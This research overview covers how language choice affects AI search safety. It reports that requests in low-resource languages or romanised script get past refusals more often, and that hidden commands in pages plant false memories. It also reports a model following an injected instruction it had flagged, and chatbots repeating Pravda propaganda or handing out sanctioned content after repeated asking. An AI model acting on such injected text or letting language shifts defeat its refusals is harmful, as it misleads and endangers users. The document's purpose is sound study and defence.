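Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and this training should give some protection against pages with dangerous instructions or hidden commands. But researchers have tested it mostly in English, so it might not stop harmful material in other languages.

In the most thorough test so far, the language of the request mattered a lot, the language of the answer mattered somewhat, and the language of the page hardly mattered. All the harmful requests in that test represent users who seek harm, so the results apply less to the woman in Finland.

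### What a fetched page does when everything is in English

Reading a web page can weaken a model's refusals even when no other language is involved. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, with and without a real web page on the same topic. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

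| What the model fetched | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A page that warns against the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A page that directly assists it | 2.91 |

Even warnings made the answers more harmful. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. The harmful details in such answers often weren't on the page, so the researchers think a page on a relevant topic prompts the model to use information it already has. When they masked the topic's key words on the page, the model went back to refusing.

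The average score also depended on when the harmful request arrived. It was 2.66 when the model fetched the page for that request, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request afterwards. The researchers suspect that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it.

Warning pages had a much weaker effect on most of the commercial models tested. The pages raised the average score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and by 0.2 to 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini models.

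### How the researchers separated three languages

In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues extended this work to English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. They reused 296 of the earlier study's pages and included the page's address in each request. They tested ten models: four small open ones, two larger open ones and four closed ones that companies offer only as a service (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1). The models had standing instructions in English to consider whether fetching a page would be appropriate and safe.

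The researchers changed one language at a time:

- For the *request language*, they translated the request and kept the page in English.
- For the *page language*, they translated the page and kept the request in English.
- For the *answer language*, they kept an English request and a translated page, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language.

The researchers measured the model's two decisions separately. One is tool admission, the decision to fetch the page, which the model makes before seeing any of it.

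admission rate = P(model fetches the page)

post-admission harm rate = P(answer is harmful, given that the model fetched the page and the answer could be scored)

Multiplying the fetch rate by the rate of harmful answers after a fetch gives roughly the share of all requests that end in a harmful answer after a fetch. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page for about 49% of English requests and gave harmful answers in 21% of those cases, for a total of 31 harmful answers. It fetched the page for 79% of Igbo requests and gave harmful answers in 77% of those cases, for a total of 179. Harmful requests therefore succeeded about 10% of the time in English and about 60% of the time in Igbo.

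### The language of the request

Across all ten models, the average admission rate was 46.9% for English requests and 67.4% for requests in the other six languages. The table breaks this down by model group.

| Models | Measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | Admission | 62% | 76% | 92% |
| Small open | Harm after admission | 64% | 58% | 53% |
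| Larger open | Admission | 33% | 41% | 40% |
| Larger open | Harm after admission | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Closed | Admission | 39% | 44% | 71% |
| Closed | Harm after admission | 47% | 67% | 61% |

The closed models became worse at both steps. The small open models fetched far more pages, but a smaller share of their answers was harmful, mostly because they often failed to understand what the user wanted.

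The admission figures are more reliable than the harm figures, because the researchers counted the fetches but relied on GPT-4o to score harm. Native speakers gave the same score as GPT-4o for 85% of sampled English answers, 81% of Chinese ones and 78% of Hindi ones, but no native speakers checked its scores in the other four languages.

Models could have a higher admission rate for harmful requests in Igbo simply because they fetch more of everything in that language. To test this, the researchers replaced the harmful instructions with requests to summarise the same pages. The closed models fetched about 95% of the pages for these harmless requests in both languages, but their admission rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, so they had become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The small open models almost stopped distinguishing between them in Igbo,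 fetching 94% of the pages for harmless requests and 92% for harmful ones.

Bad translation could also make a request seem less harmful than the original. When the researchers kept only the 202 Igbo requests that all three automated judges had accepted, the rise in admission across the ten models was still 23.3 percentage points, down from 27.5.

The type of request affects the results more. Eighty of the 296 requests are for copyrighted text, and the models usually fetched those pages even in English. For the remaining, serious requests, the closed models' admission rate was 25% in English, 27% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60% in the four lower-resource languages, so almost all of the rise was in the lower-resource languages.

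The closed models mostly understood the requests they failed to refuse. In a separate test without a tool, the researchers asked each model to summarise a request in English and say whether it was harmful. GPT-4.1 had fetched the page for 89% of the Igbo requests but labelled 92% of them as harmful in this test, so it must have fetched many pages for requests it could recognise as harmful when asked.

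Unfamiliar writing may be part of the reason. When the researchers wrote the Chinese and Hindi requests in Latin letters, the closed models' admission rate rose from 44% to 74% for Chinese and from 43% to 70% for Hindi. Translating the Igbo requests back into English before the model saw them lowered admission from 73% to 50%, still above the 39% for the original English requests. The model may refuse most reliably when a request resembles those in its safety training, although the experiment doesn't show what that training contained.

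The four closed models also fetched fewer pages in English than in any other language when the request told them to consult the web but gave no address. They chose an address themselves for 15% of the English requests and for 24% to 58% of the requests in other languages. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the user supplying the page. The test didn't cover search, because the models wrote addresses directly instead of choosing from search results.

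The admission results matter most for chatbots and agents that choose when to search the web, because an AI search tool that searches for every question never makes this first decision.

### The language of the page

Translating only the page produced no consistent rise in harm. The table shows the post-admission harm rate for English requests, averaged over the four small open models and the four closed ones. The researchers left out the two larger open models because they had run them with different limits on page length.

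| Page language | Small open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 47% |
| Chinese | 60% | 43% |
| Hindi | 62% | 48% |
| Igbo | 62% | 40% |
| Swahili | 69% | 43% |

Harm fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the small models and 3.1 in the closed ones across the four translations. The largest rise, for small models reading Swahili pages, was too uncertain to count as a real effect when the researchers compared the same requests.

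When the page was translated, the models still usually answered in English, the language of the request. The small open models did so about 83% of the time, and the closed models about 95% or more.

The averages may combine two changes that partly cancel out. Across all the closed models' answers, clear refusals fell from 49% with English pages to 43% with translated ones. Harmful answers also fell slightly, from 45% to 43%, because in 9% of the answers the model said it had trouble with the page's language. Some of those answers may have been refusals that used the language as an excuse. Others may have come from models that would have given harmful answers if they had read the page more easily. If so, better reading of Igbo or Swahili could make foreign-language pages more dangerous than they were in this test.

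### The language of the answer

Telling the closed models to write in the page's language made them give harmful answers more often. The researchers compared 1,448 pairs of answers, with the same model, request and page in each pair. 50.3% of the answers were harmful when the model was told to write in English, compared with 57.4% when it was told to write in the page's language.

The study compared answers in pairs because the instruction about the answer's language also affected whether the model fetched the page. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, produced 149 scored answers after fetching Igbo pages when told to answer in English, but only 74 when told to answer in Igbo. Comparing all the answers would have meant comparing two different sets of requests.

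Most of the rise came from Chinese and Hindi, where harm went from 52% to 64%. For Igbo and Swahili together, it barely changed, from 49% to 50%. However, harm fell sharply for GPT-4.1 in Swahili, and without that model, harm across the two languages rose by about nine points.

The model refused eight to ten percentage points less often when it had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Across all four languages, 183 answers became harmful when the required language changed but the model, request and page stayed the same. Of those, 95 had been refusals in English.

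The rise also appeared when the researchers scored the answers in other ways. With GPT-5.5 as a second judge, it was from 48.7% to 54.1%. When they translated the answers into English before GPT-4o scored them, it was still six points. Any errors the judge made in reading Chinese or Hindi therefore can't explain most of the effect.

When not told which language to answer in, the closed models answered about 94% of the Chinese and Hindi requests in a language other than English. So harm probably rose more for those requests partly because the models understood them differently and partly because they wrote the answers in another language.

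### When a harmless answer is only a failure

A model can give a harmless answer because it refuses or because it can't help. Suppose someone asks in Igbo for help with a scam. One model refuses, while another misreads the request and writes a paragraph about banking. GPT-4o rates both answers harmless, but only the first shows that the safety training worked.

To separate the two, Nawal and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sort samples of the harmless answers. The table covers the test that required answers in the page's language.

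| Models and language | Refused | Cited a language problem | Gave no usable answer | Partly or fully harmful after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, Chinese | 51% | 8% | 28% | 13% |
| Small open, Hindi | 30% | 26% | 39% | 5% |
| Small open, Igbo | 9% | 19% | 70% | 2% |
| Small open, Swahili | 25% | 17% | 55% | 3% |
| Closed, Chinese | 77% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Closed, Hindi | 78% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
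| Closed, Igbo | 81% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Closed, Swahili | 91% | 2% | 5% | 3% |

For the small models in Chinese and Hindi together, 40.0% of the harmless answers were refusals, while 51.5% either cited a language problem or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, only 18% were refusals. Most of the closed models' harmless answers were refusals.

The comprehension test results are consistent with this. The small models correctly summarised the goal of 99% of the English requests but only 10% of the Igbo ones. The closed models did so for 74% of the requests in Igbo and more than 90% in Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

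The researchers matched each request with the model's summary of it, leaving out the copyright requests. When the small models understood the lower-resource requests, harm was about the same as for the English versions (71% and 68%), but when they didn't, it fell from 64% in English to 54%. Improving a small model's Igbo without also improving its refusals in Igbo might therefore make it more harmful.

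No human checked how GPT-5.4-mini sorted the answers, and a vague answer can be a quiet refusal. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% figure drops to 34.5%, so language difficulties and failures to do the task still account for about a third of the apparently safe answers.

An unusable answer may be a good outcome when the user wants help with a crime, but someone who asks whether a supplement can replace insulin needs a clear and correct no.

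### Do foreign pages slip past safety training?

On average, translated pages did not produce more harmful answers than the English originals. This is evidence against the simple version of this claim, that a model's safety training works only on English text.

One likely reason is that the model reacts mainly to the request, which stayed in English. A page also keeps its topic when translated, and the earlier English experiments suggest that the topic causes much of the harm.

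*Relevance as a Vulnerability* shows that what a separate safety filter flags can depend heavily on the request. Llama Guard 3 flagged 86% of pairs that combined a harmful request with a page, but only 35% when the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page.

That warning sign is absent when the user asks an innocent question. The seven-language study included harmless requests, but for those it measured only whether the model fetched the page. Fetching it was reasonable, since the model had not yet read the content. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model is more likely to pass on a dangerous link or false medical claim to an innocent user when the page is in another language.

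The design also omits the Finnish and Portuguese combination. In every test, the request or the page was in English, so no model had to answer a question in one non-English language from a page in another. Models have difficulty combining information across languages, so such a pairing could make them less likely to notice a problem, or less able to use the page at all.

The researchers also chose the page in advance and translated every foreign version from English, which made the comparison fair by keeping the content the same. But a model, like a filter trained on translated examples, could recognise a scam translated from English and still miss one that a Brazilian wrote.

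The four closed models all date from 2025. Newer models may refuse more consistently across languages, but they may also read lower-resource languages better, which would remove some of the accidental protection. The results are good evidence that the languages of the request, page and answer can have different effects, but weaker evidence of how large those effects are in the latest products.

### Hidden commands in foreign-language documents

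A model that reads a page containing a hidden command has to ignore the command while still helping the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that target an assistant's memory, where it keeps facts about the user between conversations. The supplement seller could hide a line in the Portuguese page that makes the assistant record that the woman prefers natural alternatives to medicine. That false memory might affect the assistant's health advice long after she read the page.

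In the main tests, the attack planted false preferences, beliefs and personal details in 64% to nearly 100% of attempts, across six models that managed their own memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

The multilingual tests put English commands into documents translated into other languages. The foreign text did little to hide these commands from models that were scanning for them. The three larger models flagged 94% to 100% of 200 attacked multilingual documents, about the same as in the main collection. Two smaller models flagged only 68% and 86%, but they did similarly poorly on the main collection. None of the five flagged a clean document.

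Finding a command is easier than ignoring it while doing another task. Gemma-4-26B flagged almost every attacked document when it only had to scan for commands. When Pulipaka and colleagues used the same model as an assistant and put the command at the end of a document, the model saved the false memory in 61 of 125 tests. The commands in the two experiments were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, an assistant that could spot an English command on the Portuguese page when asked to look for one might obey it while answering the woman's question about insulin.

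## Has this happened in deployed AI search?

AI search products have often cited Russian propaganda sites and repeated their false claims. It is much less clear whether a false claim from a page in one language has reached someone who asked in another. Published accounts of tests mostly include the product's answer and the sites it cited, but rarely the language of the cited page. The sites also publish translations, so a false claim shown to someone who asks in German may well have come from a German page.

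### What the Pravda network publishes

Many of the tests concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in February 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, a Portuguese news report, says the network's 370 sites published about six million articles in 2025, or roughly 44 per site per day. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Nukta.

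Alyukov and colleagues describe the sites as aggregators that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the same subject. They call English the network's key language.

Centrum.cz, a Czech news portal, reports on an analysis of the network's German site by the German broadcaster NDR. The site has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023. About 80% of its sources are channels on the messaging app Telegram, some run by Russian state media such as RT and others by accounts with names like "Lame Duck". The articles include invented stories, deepfake photographs and translation errors. By June 2026 the site was publishing about 100 articles a day, compared with the average of roughly 700 a day implied by the total.

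In these cases the false claim is translated before any search tool is involved. A Russian Telegram post becomes a German article, so the retriever only has to match a German question with a German page, which is the easiest match to make. The user can read the page and might notice the translation errors if she opened it. Translated copies may also make one Telegram post look like several independent sources.

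### What the audits counted

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten chatbots and other AI tools on false claims from the network. Seven cited the network's own articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). NewsGuard ran another test in January 2026 with five false claims. Several chatbots, when asked in different languages, confirmed the network's story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had tried to sell gold from the Amulsar mine to Turkish companies at a discount.

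Alyukov and colleagues did their small audit partly in response to the first NewsGuard report. On 22 April 2025 they entered 13 English prompts into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, from both Manchester and Bern. They repeated each prompt four times per product and city, which gave 416 answers.

ISD's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* (2025) covers more languages. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The analysts connected through countries where each language is spoken, to appear as local users. ISD collected 300 answers, or 15 per product in each language if divided evenly.

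The largest of these audits comes from Demos, a British think tank. In July 2026, *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, examined material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights organisation set up in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, then head of the Wagner mercenary group. The EU and the United States have both sanctioned the foundation. According to Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, turned them into 600 questions in English, French and German, and put these to five models, which gives 3,000 answers. One claim was that Ukraine uses the remains of dead soldiers in meat products.

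NDR also put 30 questions to chatbots and counted how often they named the Pravda network as a source.

| Audit | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeated a false claim as true | About half |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported the false claim | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site | 34 of 416 (8%) |
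| ISD | Cited a source attributed to the Russian state | Nearly 18% of 300 |
| Miller and colleagues | Served the operation's aims | 16.6% of 3,000 |
| NDR | Cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 (7%) |

These percentages measure different things. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site in order to debunk it, and it can repeat a false claim without citing the site at all. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 21 answers supported a false claim, but only four of them used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini supported false claims most often, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. So a chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims has not necessarily retrieved one of its pages. The claim may have come from another source, the model's training data or the question itself.

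The Demos category includes both answers that endorsed the foundation's story and answers that presented it as one legitimate point of view. Another 30.9% of answers discussed the claims without warning that their source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

The tested systems included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*. Both are small models that had been available for at least a year, so Miller's (2026) description of the tested systems as frontier models in *AI Manipulation* is generous. Grok 4.20 did best, giving a full debunking in more than half of its answers.

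Chatbots fared better in a newer test. In August 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported on questions that NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard had built from Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines. They also did better than the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, so people who rely on these summaries may have less protection than people who ask a chatbot.

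### How the questions change the rates

An auditor can get a high or low rate from the same product by changing the questions. ISD asked neutral questions and "malicious" ones, which pushed for a pro-Russian answer. The Odessa Journal reports that just over 10% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources, compared with about 25% for malicious ones. The overall figure of 18% depends on ISD's mix of questions.

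NewsGuard's prompts have drawn the most criticism. Alyukov and colleagues object that the company did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard also confirmed to journalists at the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it had worded its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question, according to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post that mainly attacks the Demos report.

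Leading questions can be realistic, however. People often turn to a chatbot to check a claim they have just seen, as the woman in Finland does, and their question then contains the claim. Leading questions are therefore a reasonable way to test what happens to people who have already seen a rumour, but they can't show how often AI search spreads it to people who haven't. None of these audits measured how often real users ask about such claims.

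The samples are also small. NDR's two citations in 30 questions are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 21%. The 416 answers in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues come from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times. Repeating a prompt shows whether a product is consistent, but gives little evidence of how it would answer other questions.

The rise in NewsGuard's figure from 33% to about 50% has the same weakness, because the choice of claims could explain most of it. With five claims of equal weight, replacing one that every chatbot debunks with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the rate by 20 percentage points. Pplware presents the rise as a sign that chatbots got worse, but also reports that some tools had improved.

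Citation rates also differ between products. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced almost all of the 34 Pravda citations. Each product gave 104 answers, so close to a third of Copilot's answers cited Pravda, compared with 8% across all four products.

### The same question in five languages

The clearest sign that language matters is that Copilot gave different answers to the same question in different languages. A false story claimed that a Danish student had died in the attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. Nordic journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had been killed there, and the Observers team at the French broadcaster France 24 repeated the test. According to Pplware, Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French, but in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian it said the story was true.

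Because the question was the same each time, its difficulty can't explain the result. Chance could, if the journalists asked only once in each language. But Alyukov and colleagues found that Copilot changed its verdict on a claim in only about 3% to 4% of repeated trials, so chance alone seems an unlikely explanation for three wrong answers out of five. (They measured this in English, and Copilot may be less stable in Finnish.)

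Pplware doesn't say which pages Copilot used, so the cause of the error is unclear. Copilot may have found Finnish, Danish and Slovenian pages that repeated the rumour, relied on a page in another language, or found nothing useful and accepted the question's premise.

In all of these cases, Copilot could answer correctly in English and French but did not do so in the other languages. If it was searching the web, then most likely an accurate page in English or French did not reach the Finnish user. More cross-language retrieval would have helped her in that case, whereas in the supplement example it causes the harm.

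Chine Labbé, NewsGuard's head for Europe, says that chatbots now seem more resistant to false stories in widely spoken languages, above all English, and do significantly worse where propaganda is more common and fact-checkers are scarcer. Her explanation fits Finnish and Slovenian fairly well, but it fits Danish less well, since a rumour about a dead Danish student is more likely to be corrected in Danish than in most other languages. Copilot's weaker command of small languages may also be part of the reason.

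Answers can also change with the language when no harmful page is involved. Centrum.cz describes a test by researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who put seven questions about Russian narratives on Ukraine to six chatbots. The Chinese model DeepSeek was fully accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the same questions in English. The test was small, but the difference between Alice's Russian and English responses is large, and it probably reflects how Yandex built the product more than what Alice retrieved. In one case, Alice wrote an accurate answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it.

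A difference between answers in two languages is therefore weak evidence that a page in one language has reached users who asked in another. To show that it has, a tester would have to record the source page as well as the answer.

### Did any page cross?

Most of the audits provide little evidence on whether pages in one language reached users who asked in another. Alyukov and colleagues used English prompts, several of which closely followed stories on the network's English sites, so the pages that Copilot cited were probably in English too. NDR is a German broadcaster studying a German site, and its two cases were probably entirely in German. Demos asked questions in three languages, but Miller's summary combines the results into a single rate. ISD's Italian, Spanish and French questions could have led to citations of pages in other languages. However, RT publishes in several languages,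 so we would need the address of a cited RT page to tell whether its language differed from the question's.

The best candidate for a real case comes from Estonia. According to Centrum.cz, a journalist at the newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT in 2025 why Aivo Peterson, whom the article calls a Russian agent in Estonia, was facing treason charges. The journalist also asked about Oleg Ivanov, another person who spreads Kremlin narratives there. ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, which is also a main source for the Pravda network.

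TASS publishes mainly in Russian and English, so if the journalist asked in Estonian, ChatGPT almost certainly passed on material from another language. But Centrum.cz doesn't give the language of the questions or the TASS pages. *Postimees* also has a Russian edition, so the journalist may have asked in Russian and been given Russian pages, which would not be a cross-language case. The report is also second-hand and doesn't say whether ChatGPT repeated anything false. TASS can be a legitimate source for what the Russian government claims, provided the answer makes clear whose claim it is.

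If it was a crossing, it would be more worrying than the supplement example in one respect, because ChatGPT would have chosen TASS over local pages. Estonian newspapers probably covered a treason case in their own country. An English query could have led ChatGPT to TASS, which has an English service. Peec AI's figures show that ChatGPT often adds English queries to questions in other languages.

In a different kind of test in June and August 2026, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts. Gemini and the French chatbot Vibe refused at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused throughout. Some chatbots carried on even after reaching web pages that stated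 the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

The results of this test suggest that many products have no firm rule against fetching from these sites. They don't show that a chatbot would offer the material to someone who asks an ordinary question, because the test covers only users who seek it. A French speaker could presumably ask for RT's latest Russian-language stories and receive them in French, but The Insider doesn't report which languages RSF used.

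There is also some evidence that real users follow chatbots' links to Kremlin-linked sites. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight of these sites in the last three months of 2025. But the figure includes people who asked for RT by name and people who asked in Russian and opened a Russian page, so it isn't a count of misled users.

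### Deliberate targeting or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why this material surfaces. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, argues that the Pravda network probably exists mainly to influence AI systems, which it calls "LLM grooming". Its researchers explain the idea in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The term can cover both articles that end up in a model's training data and articles that a search tool retrieves when someone asks a question. Only retrieval counts as an attack on AI search in this report. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network deliberately infiltrates the data that chatbots retrieve.

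The main evidence that the sites target AI systems is that they make little sense for human readers. Centrum.cz reports that nobody has ever read most of the articles, and NDR concluded that the network writes primarily for chatbots. The Cipher Brief presents leaked documents about a Russian plan called "Project 2026" as a sign that influence campaigns are moving from social media to the sources that AI systems draw on.

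Demos adds technical evidence about the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Miller reports that 98% of the pages the team examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. The flyingpenguin post replies that a standard plug-in for the WordPress publishing system automatically adds the setting in question, a tag called "max-snippet:-1". The post also points out that the tag appears on the Demos website and on the news article that launched the report, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The Euronews article does carry the tag. This part of the Demos case is weak, because a setting that ordinary publishers use every day can't reveal an intention to manipulate AI.

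The same post argues that Demos never ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models were repeating stories from their training data. This objection is less convincing, because the answers cited 437 different links connected with the operation, which suggests that the models were often working from live pages. But a citation doesn't prove that the page shaped the answer, so training data may still have played a part.

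Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. They reason that successful grooming should produce these citations across all kinds of prompts, which they didn't find. The table gives rates calculated from their counts.

| Kind of prompt | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-known false claims that major media have debunked | 96 | 0 |
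| Five claims from the NewsGuard report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The network's millions of articles had no effect where good sources had covered the subject. This also counts against Labbé's other suggestion, that chatbots repeat Kremlin claims because there is more pro-Kremlin text online. The amount of text seems to matter only when there are few competing pages.

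The study's argument against deliberate targeting is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but doubt that this network does, because it translates everything instead of concentrating on obscure topics. Another machine-translated article costs almost nothing, though, so the network doesn't need to choose its topics. If it translates everything, it will fill some voids without having to find them first.

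The targeting explanation mostly concerns why someone published a page, and the data-void explanation mostly concerns why a search tool used it, so both can be true of the same page. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's own researcher, combines them by describing propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The evidence for the void explanation is stronger because it rests on observed citations, whereas the evidence for intent is mostly circumstantial. According to the study, overstating the threat also has a downside, since Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets.

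If data voids are the main reason, these English results are a poor guide to what users of smaller languages would see. The Copilot test supports this, though it involves only one claim. Repeating the 13 prompts in five or six smaller languages and recording the language of every cited page would be an easy way to check.

### Hidden instructions on live websites

The propaganda cases mostly involve false claims in plain view. To find out how common hidden instructions are, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A partly manual check removed tutorials and news articles about such instructions, leaving 12,075 real instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Examples from two search services for internet-connected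 computers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

Most of them have nothing to do with misleading an innocent user. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, tries to disrupt the AI system, usually by telling it to produce nonsense such as random numbers. Another 4,093 object to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 try to expose automated visitors. (One instruction can belong to several groups.)

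The group closest to the supplement seller contains 1,521 instructions meant to improve someone's reputation. Of these, 1,040 promote a product or other content and 542 tell the model to cite the page. One site used the same text on 540 pages, telling the model that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

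The researchers then tested 100 different instructions on 13 models, asking each to summarise the page. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate across all models was highest, at 3.9%, when they received the page as plain text, because this removed the formatting that showed the instruction was hidden. Small models reached 8% on plain text. Across all formats, the two closed models followed the instructions in 0.6% of trials. The tests did not involve search. The researchers also did not tailor the instructions to particular models, so a determined attacker might do better.

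The survey gives no figures by language. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase list may miss instructions in languages other than English, so their total is a minimum, and most of the instructions it leaves out could be non-English. The BrowseSafe++ collection confirms that such instructions exist on live sites.

In six of the survey's trials, a model identified an instruction on the page as malicious but followed it anyway, in one case by switching its answer to German. A hidden line can therefore change the language of an answer as well as its content, and a user who can't read the page would have no way of knowing why.

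## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

The operator of an AI search tool can act at every stage between the Portuguese page and the Finnish answer. Most available measurements come from tests using Wikipedia questions or harmful prompts, so they only roughly indicate how well a defence would stop a false web page in another language.

### Searching fewer languages

If the tool searches only Finnish pages, it can't retrieve the seller's page unless the seller translates it. This is simple and takes little compute, but users also lose every good page in other languages.

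Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, measured that loss on three sets of questions. Each model answered from five Wikipedia passages, either in the question's language only or in any language. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when limited to passages in the question's language.

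| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Command-R | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.1 | 8.4 |

One compromise is to search in both English and the user's language. Searching all languages still did better on average, though two combinations of model and question set were exceptions.

English speakers would hardly notice a language restriction. In *CroSearch-R1*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) started with the English, French, Thai and Arabic Wikipedias and removed one at a time. Removing English clearly worsened answers to French, Thai and Arabic questions, but removing any other language did little harm to answers to English questions. French pages helped a good deal with Arabic questions, and Arabic pages with French ones, but the benefit between Thai and Arabic was small. A company that tested a language restriction only on English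 questions would therefore conclude that it does almost no harm.

The same study found that ordinary RAG methods got worse as the number of languages grew, which conflicts with the results in the table. Qi and colleagues used small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but model size may not explain the conflict, because in the other study Llama-3-8B gained more from extra languages than the two larger models did.

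Their own method is a compromise that trains a model to search in the question's language first, then in all languages if it still lacks information, and finally in English. The larger version answered 27.8% of Thai questions correctly, compared with 25.3% for a similar search model trained without this method. But this search order offers little protection to the woman in Finland, because the Finnish search finds nothing about the supplement, so the model then searches all languages and finds the seller.

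### Blocking sources

A tool can also keep a list of banned websites and drop all their results before they reach the model. This works as well in Lao as in English because it doesn't depend on reading the page. It also costs very little to run, and users lose few good pages if the list is accurate.

But a block applies to an address, and the same text can appear at another one. Blocking RT's site doesn't block a German copy of an RT story on a Pravda site that opened last week. An operator could look for translated copies by comparing the embeddings of new pages with those of blocked pages. However, the defence would then depend on the page's text again, and it would probably also catch news articles that quote RT to correct it.

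The supplement seller wouldn't be on a blocklist until someone reported the site. An *allowlist*, which permits only chosen sources, would exclude the site from the start, even if its page were translated into Finnish. For questions about stopping a medicine, the allowlist might contain health agencies, hospitals and medical publishers.

With such a list, the tool would find nothing about an obscure supplement and would have to say so. That would be a good answer to the woman's question, especially if the tool added that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin. An allowlist for every topic would do much more damage, because it would exclude small newspapers, specialist blogs and local associations. Someone also has to judge the publishers in each language, so the list would probably be shortest for the languages that already have the fewest pages.

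### What EU law requires

EU sanctions give one blocklist legal force. In March 2022, the Council of the EU amended Regulation 833/2014 to forbid operators from broadcasting content from listed Russian outlets, or from enabling or facilitating its broadcast by any means. RT and Sputnik were the first outlets listed.

The 2022 text gives internet service providers, video-sharing platforms and apps as examples, but doesn't mention search engines or language models. An AI search tool that shows long extracts from RT seems close to distributing RT's content. It is less clear whether the ban covers a two-sentence summary that names RT as the source of a false claim, or a translated copy on a site that isn't listed. The test by Reporters Without Borders suggests that most chatbots block these outlets weakly, if at all.

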